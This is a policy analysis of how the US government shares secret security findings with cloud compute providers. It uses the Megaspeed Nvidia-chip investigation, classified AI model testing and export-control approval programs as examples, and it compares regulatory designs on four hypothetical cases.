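The argument for secrecy is that disclosure would expose sources and help the target. If the department described the intercepted message, the customer would stop using that channel, and people who had spoken to American intelligence might go to prison. Sometimes even the type of evidence is sensitive. The Justice Department's *Security Clearance Adjudications by the DOJ Access Review Committee* (2011) concluded that merely telling someone that the government was using surveillance evidence could raise constitutional problems if the notice revealed privileged security information. A hostile company could also apply for licenses or file lawsuits mainly to find out what officials knew.

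These are good reasons to withhold the evidence. They also justify withholding some criteria, because a front company that knew which payment patterns triggered an alert would avoid them. They justify withholding the charge much less often. The customer already knows whether it works for the Chinese military, so stating the charge reveals only that officials suspect it, and the order to close its account has mostly revealed that already. But if the charge includes a fact known to so few people that stating it would identify whoever disclosed it, officials could describe the charge more generally.

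The argument for disclosure is that nobody can correct a mistake without knowing the charge. Supreme Court judges faced this problem in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene, an engineer and executive at a Navy contractor, lost his security clearance because of statements from informants he could not question. His employer considered him loyal and outstanding, but without a clearance he lost his job and could not find similar work. The judges ruled for him because neither Congress nor the president had authorized such a procedure. They did not decide whether Congress could authorize one.

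Similar mistakes would be easy to make about companies. Two Chinese names written with different characters can look identical in the Latin alphabet, and hundreds of unrelated companies may share a registration agent's address. A customer could clear up such a mistake in an hour, but a judge who sees only the file might never notice it.

In a cloud rental, though, the company that can challenge the decision often lacks the facts to do so. The Ohio company can go to court over its lost contract, but it may know little about its customer's owners. The customer knows who they are but may be a foreign company without constitutional rights. Telling the provider about the allegation therefore achieves little unless the provider can tell the customer. A law should allow that by default and require officials to give a judge specific reasons for forbidding it.

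The length of the secrecy also matters. Officials can block an account today and disclose the charge in two weeks, after they have protected the source. That delay is tolerable if the customer has not started its run. If the customer is halfway through a 90-day run on 10,000 H100s, a wrongful stop could waste more than $20 million of computing time, unless the customer has saved its progress and can get the chips back. For ongoing runs, a hearing should be required within days.

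The United States already uses a compromise in aviation. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) once refused to give people who appealed its decisions the details of classified allegations. AVweb's *…Classified Charges Explained* reports that the agency must now give them an unclassified summary, while an administrative judge reads the full evidence. The person can ask the judge to review the summary. This is close to the European minimum, and Congress could improve on it by adding a lawyer with security clearance to argue about the secret evidence. Some cases would still fail because even a summary would be too dangerous to release. In a case involving a compute provider, officials could often respond by monitoring the account or asking for better customer checks, so losing seems less harmful than in a case involving a terrorism suspect.

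### Withdrawing a certificate and refusing a first license

A company usually has stronger rights when it loses something it already has than when it is refused something new. Ralls had already bought the windfarms, but according to JD Supra, most companies notify CFIUS before they complete a purchase, when they have less property at stake. The Ohio company would resemble Ralls if the government withdrew its three-year certificate, because it would have relied on the certificate to build sites and sign customers.

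The APA also protects license holders, and it defines "license" broadly enough to include a certificate. Before an agency withdraws a license, it must give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply. This requirement doesn't apply to willful violations or when public health, interest or safety requires faster action. In China Telecom's case, the government argued that this exception covered national security. The judges did not decide this because they found that the company had been given enough chances anyway. A certified provider would be unwise to count on this protection in a security case unless Congress wrote it into the certificate law.

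The provider also could not argue that the authority lacked power to withdraw a certificate merely because the law didn't mention it. Another Chinese carrier made that argument in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), and the Ninth Circuit held that the power to issue certificates implies a power to revoke them. Congress has another reason to write a procedure for withdrawal, since an implied power has none of its own.

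A first application for an export license is at the other extreme. The applicant has no license to lose, BIS has wide discretion, and the APA does not apply. The applicant may get a general reason and 20 days to answer, but probably has no constitutional right to more. A first application for a certificate would fall in between. If the law entitled every provider that met a published standard to a certificate, a qualified applicant could argue that officials had denied it something it was already owed.

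The government may have the same security concerns when it refuses a first authorization as when it revokes an existing one. In *Pacific Networks Corp. v. FCC* (2023), the D.C. Circuit recounts that the FCC refused China Mobile its first authorization in 2019, then revoked China Telecom's existing one over the same concerns. The court upheld the revocation of Pacific Networks' authorizations and rejected its complaint that the procedure was inadequate. Because China Telecom and Pacific Networks already held authorizations, they had a fuller chance to respond, but both still lost them.

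The February 2027 deadline for foreign data centers with existing Chinese customers creates a borderline case. If BIS refuses one a license, it will formally have rejected a first application, but the data center will lose a customer it already had. An American company that owned such a site could argue that BIS was taking away an existing contract and therefore owed the company at least the process Ralls received. BIS would probably answer that the company had never held a license and that a contract doesn't create a right to one.

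## How a confidential finding reaches a provider

If the intercepted message about the Ohio company's customer is genuine, the intelligence agency has to send its conclusion to the Commerce Department, the department has to instruct the company, and the company has to tell the customer something when it closes the account. Each of the three usually passes on less information than it received.

The agency normally sends a written report rather than the message itself, and it can forbid recipients to share or act on the report without its permission. To make sharing easier, agencies often add a "tear line". Below it, they repeat the main point at a lower classification and leave out the source. The Commerce officials therefore get a summary, and perhaps some of the evidence if they ask for it and hold the right clearances.

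The Ohio company gets less information because most of its employees have no clearance. Officials can show them only unclassified material and may send an instruction without an explanation. The customer may get only an email saying that the company has closed the customer's account under the terms of service. If officials forbid the company to mention the government, the customer can't tell whether the cause is a government instruction, which might call for a lawyer, or an unpaid bill.

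The government can also lose useful facts if it sends the Ohio company only an instruction, because the company then has no reason to check its records. Those records cover who logs in, from where, and who pays. They might confirm the suspicion or show that the agency has confused two companies with similar names.

How much gets through depends largely on the channel officials choose.

| Channel | Recipients | What they receive | What the customer learns | Main weakness |
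|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public listing | Everyone | A name and a short reason | The same | It often comes late, and it warns the target |
| "Is informed" letter | The companies that BIS writes to | An instruction about certain items, recipients or destinations | Nothing, until its orders stop arriving | Other suppliers can carry on |
| Condition on a certificate or license | The holder | A rule to follow, usually without the reason for it | Whatever the holder may repeat | It covers only one holder |
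| Confidential yes-or-no answer | The provider that asked | Yes or no | That the provider turned it away | Nobody outside can spot a mistake |

### Listings, letters and conditions

A public listing gives every provider the same information on the same day. According to the Federal Register, a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on the Entity List. The committee needs reasonable cause based on specific facts, which is much less than a prosecutor needs. But a listed company can set up a new company under another name within days.

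A company may also be on a government list without its name being public. The Pentagon keeps a list of Chinese military companies, but the law requires it to publish only the unclassified portion, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). A provider that searches the published names can't know whether there are others.

An "is informed" letter is faster and quieter. In August 2022, US officials told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to send its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. They cited the risk of military use and gave no evidence. The public found out within a week because Nvidia had to tell its investors. A privately owned cloud company would have no such duty. According to WilmerHale, the November 2026 rule added another "is informed" provision, which lets BIS notify companies individually or by amending its regulations.

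The letter binds only the company that receives it. If BIS told Nvidia to stop supplying a data center in Johor, a reseller with Nvidia chips in its warehouse could still supply it, unless another rule applied. BIS would have to write to every likely seller, and each extra letter would make a leak more likely. A letter also wouldn't work against the Ohio company's customer, because an American company renting out chips in Ohio isn't exporting anything.

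Officials can use a condition on a license or certificate to pass on a finding without stating it. Axios reported in December 2024 that a license for Microsoft's site in the United Arab Emirates barred people on the Entity List and people from countries under US arms embargoes. If officials put the same long list of excluded institutes into every license, a newly suspected institute on it would attract little notice, but adding its name alone to one license would make the suspicion obvious.

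### How the FBI checks laboratory workers

The United States already uses confidential yes-or-no answers to screen people who work with dangerous pathogens. Under the Bioterrorism Act of 2002, a laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Agriculture Department and name everyone who will have access. Each person sends the FBI a form and fingerprints. The FBI searches criminal, immigration and national security databases and tells the registering agency whether the person falls into any of the categories in the law.

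The agency automatically refuses people in some categories, such as those convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. It may also refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of acting for a foreign power. An approval lasts up to three years.

The agency tells the laboratory whether it may give the person access. The agency must also notify a person it refuses, but the statute does not expressly require it to give reasons. The person has 180 days to ask for a review. In that review, officials may rely on information they withhold from the person if disclosing it could harm national security or an investigation. A person who then goes to court may learn more, because the judge can read the secret documents privately and, if the person needs to answer part of them, let the government provide a redacted version or a summary.

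A similar check on compute customers would be quick and would protect sources. Before signing a large contract, the Ohio company would send the government the names of the customer, its directors and its owners, and get an answer within days. But this check would be easier to evade than the one on scientists, who can be identified by their fingerprints, because a front company can hire directors with clean records. A hostile government could also send five front companies to five providers and keep using the ones that passed. Officials could make that expensive by answering only for very large orders, where each attempt would require a plausible business and a large deposit.

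Even with a fairly accurate check, many of the refused customers would be honest. Suppose six of the 600 large customers a year in the earlier example are fronts. If the check detects half the fronts and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest customers, it refuses three fronts and about six honest companies. About two-thirds of the refusals are mistakes, so there is good reason to give refused customers at least a summary they can answer. The other three fronts pass, so a provider should treat a pass as "no known objection" and still do its own checks.

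### Megaspeed from 2024 to the handover

Singapore-based Megaspeed buys Nvidia chips, places them in data centers in Southeast Asia and rents their computing power to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces Megaspeed's origin to an offshore unit that the Chinese gaming company 7Road created in 2023. American investigators suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips reached China illegally. Megaspeed denies this, and US authorities had announced no charges against it by late November 2026.

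A BIS official visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia in September 2024, according to an Arabic account of New York Times reporting, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. The official found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, which suggested that someone might ship it elsewhere after the inspection. American officials had no conclusive proof but passed their concerns to Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia. Other providers heard nothing, though they could have seen from commercial trade records that an obscure company was importing an extraordinary number of chips. Swan, Haberman and colleagues, in *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*, put purchases by Megaspeed's Malaysian sister company at $4.8 billion or more between June 2024 and February 2026.

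In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that a supplier can cut off a customer this way without public notice. A data-center owner considering Megaspeed as a tenant could not have looked up Nvidia's list, and Nvidia's website still listed Megaspeed as an official cloud partner.

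How far Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed is disputed. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, received large shipments for another eight months, either from Nvidia or through other firms. Nvidia argues that the Commerce Department had given permission. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the company said in November 2025 that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. BIS would have settled the matter by telling Nvidia in a letter either to stop or that it could continue.

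By then BIS had become more guarded about the case. Nvidia's general counsel asked a senior Commerce official about it in late summer 2025. In the following weeks, according to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, BIS staff were told not to mention Megaspeed or Speedmatrix in external communications. A landlord that asked BIS about its tenant would presumably have got no useful answer. BIS says it handles all enforcement "strictly by the book".

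Late in 2025 the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work and took over the case as a criminal investigation. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* calls the handover unusual, because the Commerce investigators had spent months on the case and could have restricted Megaspeed's access to American technology themselves. It adds that the sequence of events does not show that Nvidia caused the transfer or got favorable treatment. Prosecutors often have good reasons to ask a regulator to wait, since a public listing might lead a suspect to destroy records. A transfer can also cut the regulator off from new evidence, because grand jury secrecy limits what prosecutors can share with it.

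### The reported intelligence conclusion

The New York Times revealed the Commerce investigation in October 2025. After that, any provider that followed the news knew that officials suspected Megaspeed, though not how strong their evidence was. The purchases continued, and Hindustan Times reports that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors that November, worth about $787 million. By National Law Review's figure for the B300 chip, those processors have nearly 80 times the computing power that now requires a license for Chinese users. Megaspeed's largest landlord later dropped it as a tenant, for reasons that Hindustan Times does not give.

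At about the time of that first article, officials briefed President Trump on a separate, much more secret finding. Swan and colleagues report that American officials had concluded from surveillance that Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive (the two are not related). They say the president chose not to act on it. Nobody gave Jensen Huang a defensive briefing, the warning that agencies sometimes give Americans targeted by foreign spies. It is unclear whether officials withheld the warning to protect the surveillance.

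Nvidia's spokesman told the reporters that the company was confident the government would tell it if anyone posed a threat to American industry. If the reporting is right, that confidence was misplaced, and other suppliers were no better informed. Officials may stay silent because a matter is serious, so a provider can't treat their silence as clearance.

The conclusion is contested. China's embassy called the accusation a groundless smear. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* relays CNN's report that American officials disagreed about the evidence, and that Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not concluded whether she was a spy. CNN also reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had sent senior officials a classified memo about the intercepts. A provider that read only the first news story would have thought the question more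 settled than it was.

### The joint statement and the Entity List

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments issued a joint statement about the investigation of Megaspeed. Other companies could now learn officially that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list 17 months earlier. They still had to reconcile two accounts of Singapore's inquiry. Megaspeed said the inquiry had ended with no adverse action against it. The Singaporean authorities said they were still investigating the company and six people, according to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*. They had also given Alice Huang a stern warning for playing down her role in the company and barred her from entering the country.

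BIS announced on November 23 that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the filing cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. That sentence gives a conclusion without evidence and doesn't mention spying. They say the same filing named a Singapore-based unit of Alibaba, which denied ever diverting restricted chips. The charge was so general that the company could say little else.

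The listing came 26 months after the visit to Malaysia. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm* reports that other agencies had proposed the listing and that the Commerce Department had not acted. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that four agencies had wanted it for months but that "Commerce has the pen". Formally, the interagency committee adds names by majority vote, but the Commerce Department chairs the committee and publishes the result, so it can probably delay a decision even when it is outnumbered.

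These were the first additions to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). A cloud company that searched the list every month in between would not have found Megaspeed or any other new suspect.

Experts disagree about how much the listing changed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that BIS had left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Since TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan, he thought the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's purchases. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips. For those chips, this seems the better reading, and it means the listing matters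 because BIS will now refuse Megaspeed a license by default. Under the November rule alone, Megaspeed would have needed a license but could have hoped to get one.

The listing restricts what suppliers may send to Megaspeed. It doesn't directly require a landlord to evict the company or a customer to stop renting from it. US export rules do forbid a landlord from storing or servicing chips it knows arrived illegally, but a landlord can't tell from the one-sentence reason given for the listing which chips, if any, those are.

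### Secret tests of AI models

Officials can also reach a secret conclusion about a model. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the NSA sets the standard and decides which models meet it. A model that meets it is a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", which are companies that get early access. Participation is voluntary. The order does not publish a definition of a covered model or criteria for trusted partners.

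CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models, has also released less information. On May 5 the department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would submit new models for testing, but it had removed the announcement from its website by May 11, Reuters found. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources. CAISI continued its tests internally, but cloud companies could no longer read new government assessments of models' abilities, which made it harder for them to judge the models their customers were running.

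Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The first release, in September, was 132 pages long. Officials had blacked out almost everything except the names of some people involved, as Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides then reached an agreement, but in October the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

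Semafor partly defends the secrecy. The framework could give the government a head start in understanding new tools for cyberattack and defense, which any country would want to keep private. The science of testing is also so young that there may be little of value to hide. Another reason for secrecy is that a developer that had seen the test questions could train its model to pass, or to look less capable than it was.

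Critics reply that medicines and cars don't undergo secret tests, a comparison Semafor also makes. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, calls secret criteria "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists objects more narrowly that when one official both writes and applies the standard, no outside expert can catch an error. It proposes that the evaluation standards be checked by federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and take no money from developers. It also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners.

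Under this compromise, the government could keep the most sensitive information secret (its test questions and the details of any newly found cyberattack) but publish the kinds of ability it measures and what happens after a high score. A developer would then know whether to expect a 30-day wait, and an outsider could ask whether officials had treated two similar models alike.

According to public accounts, the order gives duties to government agencies and asks developers to cooperate, but none of these accounts describes a duty for compute providers. On that reading, if the NSA classed an OpenAI model as covered, Oracle would not have to stop the next training run at Abilene and might never hear of the decision. Google and Microsoft might hear of decisions about their own models because they are developers as well as cloud companies, but it is unclear whether they could tell their cloud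 divisions. A classified instruction to a provider could also exist without outsiders knowing.

An official who wanted to stop a domestic run because of such a finding might therefore just phone the cloud company. If the company complied, its customer might sue for breach of contract, and the company might have no document to show the judge.

### What a workable notice would contain

A standard written notice would remove much of this uncertainty. If Congress authorized the Commerce Department to issue one, the Ohio company might receive something like this.

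| Part of the notice | Content |
|---|---|
| Authority | The section of the law that allows the order, and the name of the official who signed it |
| Charge | "Your customer takes instructions from a research institute of the Chinese military" |
| Action | Start no new training runs for this customer, and close the account in 14 days |
| Who may know | The company's lawyers and the staff who carry out the order, then the customer after 14 days |
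| Expiry | 90 days, unless an official renews the order and gives reasons |
| Protection | The customer can't sue the company for complying in good faith |
| Contact | An official with a clearance who can answer questions and receive the company's records |

The agency that produced the finding should write the charge when it sends its report, much as it writes a tear line now. If officials ask for a summary months later, the people who understood the source may have changed jobs. Officials can also give a summary to a Malaysian operator, whose staff will probably never hold American clearances.

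Cleared staff at the provider would help officials catch mistakes before they act. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell computing to the US military for classified work, so they already employ people with clearances. The Ohio company may have none, but the Department of Homeland Security sponsors clearances for some employees of critical infrastructure companies. A cleared employee could compare the intercepted message with the customer's log-ins and point out that the dates don't match. The employee could not explain the problem to an uncleared manager, so the company would still need the written summary. Google would also have to keep these employees apart from its AI researchers, as it would customer files.

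An expiry date makes someone look at the case again. The FBI has to review its gag orders on recipients of national security letters, which are demands for customer records, both three years after an investigation begins and when it closes. Three years would be far too long for a customer with a 90-day training run. If officials had imposed a temporary 90-day block on Megaspeed in late 2025, they would have had to decide in early 2026 whether to list the company or let it trade. Instead, Megaspeed kept buying chips while the agencies disagreed.

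Banking law offers a model for protecting companies that comply. A bank that reports a suspicious customer is immune from lawsuits over the report. Police sometimes want the customer's account kept open because they can learn more by watching the money. Under FinCEN guidance, they should then ask the bank in writing and state how long the request lasts, up to six months. Nvidia says the government told it that it did not need to cut off Megaspeed. That claim would be easy to check if BIS had to give such answers in writing.

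The protection should depend on the company's honesty. Bloomberg found that the inventories Nvidia gave the government left out 50,000 of the chips it had sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners. Nvidia later said it had found the missing hardware in other warehouses. An official who lets a supplier carry on after seeing a figure that wrong has not approved what was actually happening, even if the supplier's mistake was innocent.

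A bank may not tell customers that it has reported them. A compute provider needs a similar rule, at least while investigators are collecting evidence, because a warned customer could copy its model and disappear. Closing the account would also warn the customer, so officials have to decide whether to stop the customer or watch it. Watching is riskier here than in banking. If the customer is 60 days into a 90-day training run, another month of surveillance may let it finish the model. The rule should forbid disclosure without requiring the provider to lie, since a false explanation such as unpaid bills could mislead an innocent customer for months.

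The public can learn how often officials use these powers without learning any names. US law already lets companies report, in broad bands such as 0 to 499, how many national security demands they receive. BIS could publish yearly figures for its letters, refusals and temporary blocks, including how long the blocks lasted on average and how many of these actions it withdrew after a company objected. It would also need to use bands, because there are so few large providers that a count of one might identify the customer.

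Totals for licenses are less sensitive and at least as useful. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11. None had shipped by then. A quarterly total would have given the public that figure months earlier without revealing any sources.

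## The designs compared on the same cases, and a combined design

Before BIS controlled whom foreign data centers could serve, it tried approving some of them in advance. A data center that passed an official review would become a "validated end user" and could import chips without a license for each shipment. BIS later added a similar approval for companies that design chips. Both approvals are part of export control, but they resemble certification and are the closest thing to a trial of certification for AI computing.

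### Data centers as validated end users

The program for data centers began on October 2, 2024. It extended an older program that had approved particular companies' sites in China since 2007 and also covered India. Under BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), data centers could apply if they were in a country where advanced chips needed a license, except countries under a US arms embargo.

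An applicant had to list its current and potential customers and disclose its dealings with companies on US sanctions and export lists. It had to describe its guards, log-in controls, network and staff vetting, and explain how it kept banned equipment out of its supply chain. It also had to document how much computing power its customers needed for their various uses, which officials could have compared with the number of chips it ordered. BIS expected ten applications and counted them under a general paperwork estimate of 29.4 minutes per form, which must be far too low for this one.

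Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments reviewed each application. The applicant's government also had to give the United States assurances about the safe use of the technology, so a well-run company could be refused because of its government. BIS would set out the conditions in an approval letter and might, for instance, limit the computing power that customers from countries of concern could use. The data center had to admit American inspectors and report every six months on its chips, its customers and their usage. BIS could suspend or revoke all or part of the approval. A data center that was refused could still receive chips under ordinary licenses.

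BIS does not seem to have announced any approvals under this program. It would have added approved companies to a public list in its regulations, so the program may well have ended without any participants.

### Universal and national approval

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025 as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, would have made approval much more valuable by extending the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. Exceptions covered 18 close allies, while countries under arms embargoes could have obtained almost nothing. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calls the remaining countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, the "middle tier". Each would have had a national allowance, and companies without approval would have raced one another for a share of it.

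BIS divided the data-center program into universal and national status. According to Mondaq, companies from the United States and certain allied countries could apply for universal status, a single approval to build data centers in most of the world. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. A company with a million chips could therefore have installed up to 70,000 in Malaysia. National status was open to companies from any country without an arms embargo, but covered only specified sites up to a specified size. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculated that it still gave a middle-tier company access to more than six times its entire country's allowance.

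These limits on location had little to do with security. Even a company with perfect security would have broken the terms of its approval by putting 8 percent of its chips in Malaysia. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the wider purpose as making sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The approval was a way of deciding where the industry would grow as well as a security certificate.

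Companies had 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year for some of the security terms, according to BIS. In May 2025, just before the 120 days ended, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the rule in November 2026, and Holland & Knight lists the data-center program among the parts removed. On the same day, BIS began requiring licenses for chips bound for Malaysia and four other countries, where approval under that program would have been most useful. It kept a form of advance approval for the United Arab Emirates, where a new license requirement does not apply if every party to the transaction is on a preapproved list.

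### Approved and authorized chip designers

The approval for chip designers addresses a different problem, which is that a factory such as TSMC may be unable to tell from a design whether a customer's chip will go into a phone network or an AI data center. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS told factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The presumption doesn't apply to approved or authorized designers, so the factory can rely on their account of what the chip is. A real AI chip stays controlled whoever designed it.

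A designer becomes approved by applying to BIS and getting onto a published list, which started with about 30 names. Authorized status depends mainly on where a company is headquartered. Under the 2025 rule, designers from Taiwan and a group of mostly allied countries qualified without a full review if they had no Chinese parent, though the factory had to collect information about them and report to BIS. BIS intended authorized status to be temporary, and from April 2026 a designer was to keep it for only 180 days after applying for full approval.

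Other designers could still avoid the presumption if the factory or an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrowed these alternatives for designers in certain countries. Israeli companies can't become authorized, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved. An Israeli company designing a chip for network switches may now need a license that a Taiwanese competitor with the same design does not.

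### What these approvals show about certification

Four departments agreed on what to ask a provider under the data-center program, but hardly anyone seems to have gone through a review. We therefore can't learn from the program whether the questions would have exposed a front company, how long a review took or what it cost. Companies had little time to apply, because BIS rewrote the program 15 weeks after creating it and, after another four months, announced that it would not enforce the new version.

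Designer approval has been used more, but it involves simpler checks. Anyone with the finished chip can count its transistors or measure its speed, whereas a cloud provider's customers and their purposes change every month. The designer program is therefore better evidence that BIS can maintain a list of trusted companies than that it can supervise a cloud provider.

In 2025, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* removed Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese operations and a former Intel factory from the older program for sites in China, with 120 days' notice. BIS had changed its policy on chip factories in China and does not seem to have accused the companies of breaking their terms. If a certificate is meant to show that a company meets a technical standard, officials should not be able to withdraw it because of a policy change like this.

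### A Malaysian data center with a Chinese customer

In the following cases, the certificate law covers providers that rent more than 50 million TPP, or about 3,200 H100s, to one customer. The export rules are those of November 2026. The safety law is modeled on the FRONTIER Act and also forbids providers to start a run above 10²⁶ operations if the customer has not declared the run.

Suppose a company in Johor bought 4,000 H100s in 2025 and rents 1,000 of them to a Singapore firm whose parent is in Shenzhen. The rental comes to 15.8 million TPP, so the Johor company needs an export license to continue. It has to find this out itself by looking into its customer's ownership. BIS may then take 90 days or more to decide on the license.

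The operator may have thought its existing business was safe. In May 2026, BIS (2026) said that, "until further notice", its guidance on chip exports did not require genuine data-center operators to stop using chips they already had. The notice came in November, but if the operator ignores it, BIS may not learn of the rental until the operator orders more chips and the seller asks for its customer records, which could take years.

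The abandoned data-center program would have revealed the customer sooner, though perhaps not before the customer had finished its run. A 90-day run started on January 2 would end in early April, but the operator's report for that half-year was not due until July 15. Approved data centers also had to report material changes promptly, and a condition in the approval letter could have specified that a new Chinese customer was a material change.

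An American certificate law would not apply to the Johor company. Even if the company held a certificate voluntarily, this rental would be less than a third of the assumed threshold. The safety law would not apply either, because the customer's 90-day run would use only 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

### A US developer with its own chips

A developer in Texas owns 50,000 H100s and trains a model on them for 90 days. The run reaches 10²⁶ operations on day 59 and ends at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Export controls do not apply, because the chips stay in Texas and BIS no longer controls the weights of such models.

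Under the safety law, the developer must declare the run and follow its published safety framework. A large enough developer must also hire an independent verification organization. That organization reports at least every six months, so the run could begin and end between two reports. This matters less if the organization can examine the model before release, but the developer may already be using the model internally by then.

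No cloud company can confirm the developer's figures. A site of this size draws roughly 70 megawatts with cooling, so the electricity company can tell whether the chips were busy, but not whether they trained the declared model or a second one. A certificate would help only if the law required one for any large cluster, rented out or not. The safety regulator would then have certified usage records to compare with the developer's declaration.

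### A new provider with one very large customer

A start-up in Nebraska with 12 employees borrows money to buy 10,000 H100s and leases all of them to one AI developer for two years. It needs a certificate before it can begin. The assessor can inspect the building and the network but has no past customer files to sample, and the company has never had to close an account.

At $2 per chip-hour, the rent is about $3.4 million a week. FedRAMP's faster route took about five weeks by the government's estimate, and a similar wait would cost the start-up $17 million. The older route averaged more than a year, and a wait that long would probably bankrupt the start-up. Monitoring would cost far less, at $1 million a year, so a government worried about small firms should care about speed at least as much as fees.

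The start-up also needs a single customer's payments to repay its loans. It will not want to report that customer or ask awkward questions about a new investor. An assessor can check that a procedure exists, but that doesn't make the company independent. The authority could reduce the problem by having the usage meters send it their figures directly, so that managers can't delay a report.

The safety law applies to this customer late, because the customer would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 H100s. The start-up would also have to find out whether the customer was training one large model or several smaller ones. Export controls do not apply in Nebraska. If the start-up were in Ireland, the server maker would have to ask about its customer before delivering the chips, which is earlier than any of the other checks.

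### A confidential finding about an old customer

A cloud company in Virginia has served the same developer for six years without trouble. The developer is 45 days into a 90-day run on 10,000 chips when an intelligence agency secretly reports that the developer's new owner works for a foreign spy service.

The certificate authority could order the company to close the account, if the law gave it that power, but its assessors could not judge the report. It might be tempted to delay renewing the provider's certificate instead, because that requires less explanation. This would penalize the provider for something it could not have known.

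BIS could send a letter within a day if the chips were in Ireland and export controls applied to the customer, but it has no equivalent power over chips in Virginia. The safety law allows an emergency order only if a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials whose real objection was to the owner would have to make a case about the model. Congress's emergency economic powers might cover a foreign owner, though they were not designed for supervising a cloud account.

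The customer could also lose its run before it gets a hearing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could wait up to 30 days for a hearing after asking for one, and this run has only 45 days left.

The table sets out all four cases.

| Case | Design | Who acts, and on what information | How soon | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian data center | Certificate | Nobody in the United States | Never | The law does not reach the operator |
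| Malaysian data center | Export controls | The operator, then BIS, on the customer's ownership | Up to 90 days after an application, plus pauses | An operator that keeps quiet may escape notice until its next chip order |
| Malaysian data center | Safety law | Nobody | Never | The run is far too small |
| Developer's own site | Certificate | Assessors, on chips, security and usage, if the law covers private clusters | Before operation, then at each assessment | A law limited to rentals misses the site |
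| Developer's own site | Export controls | Nobody | Never | The chips stay in the country |
| Developer's own site | Safety law | The developer and its assessor, on declarations and model tests | Declaration before the run, reports every six months | Most figures come from the developer |
| New provider | Certificate | Assessors, on the site and written procedures | Weeks or months before the first rental | Delay can ruin the firm, which also can't afford to lose its customer |
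| New provider | Export controls | Nobody in Nebraska; the server maker if the site is abroad | Before delivery | Domestic customers get no check |
| New provider | Safety law | The customer and provider, on the declared run | Before a run above 10²⁶ operations | The provider may not know how many models the customer is training |
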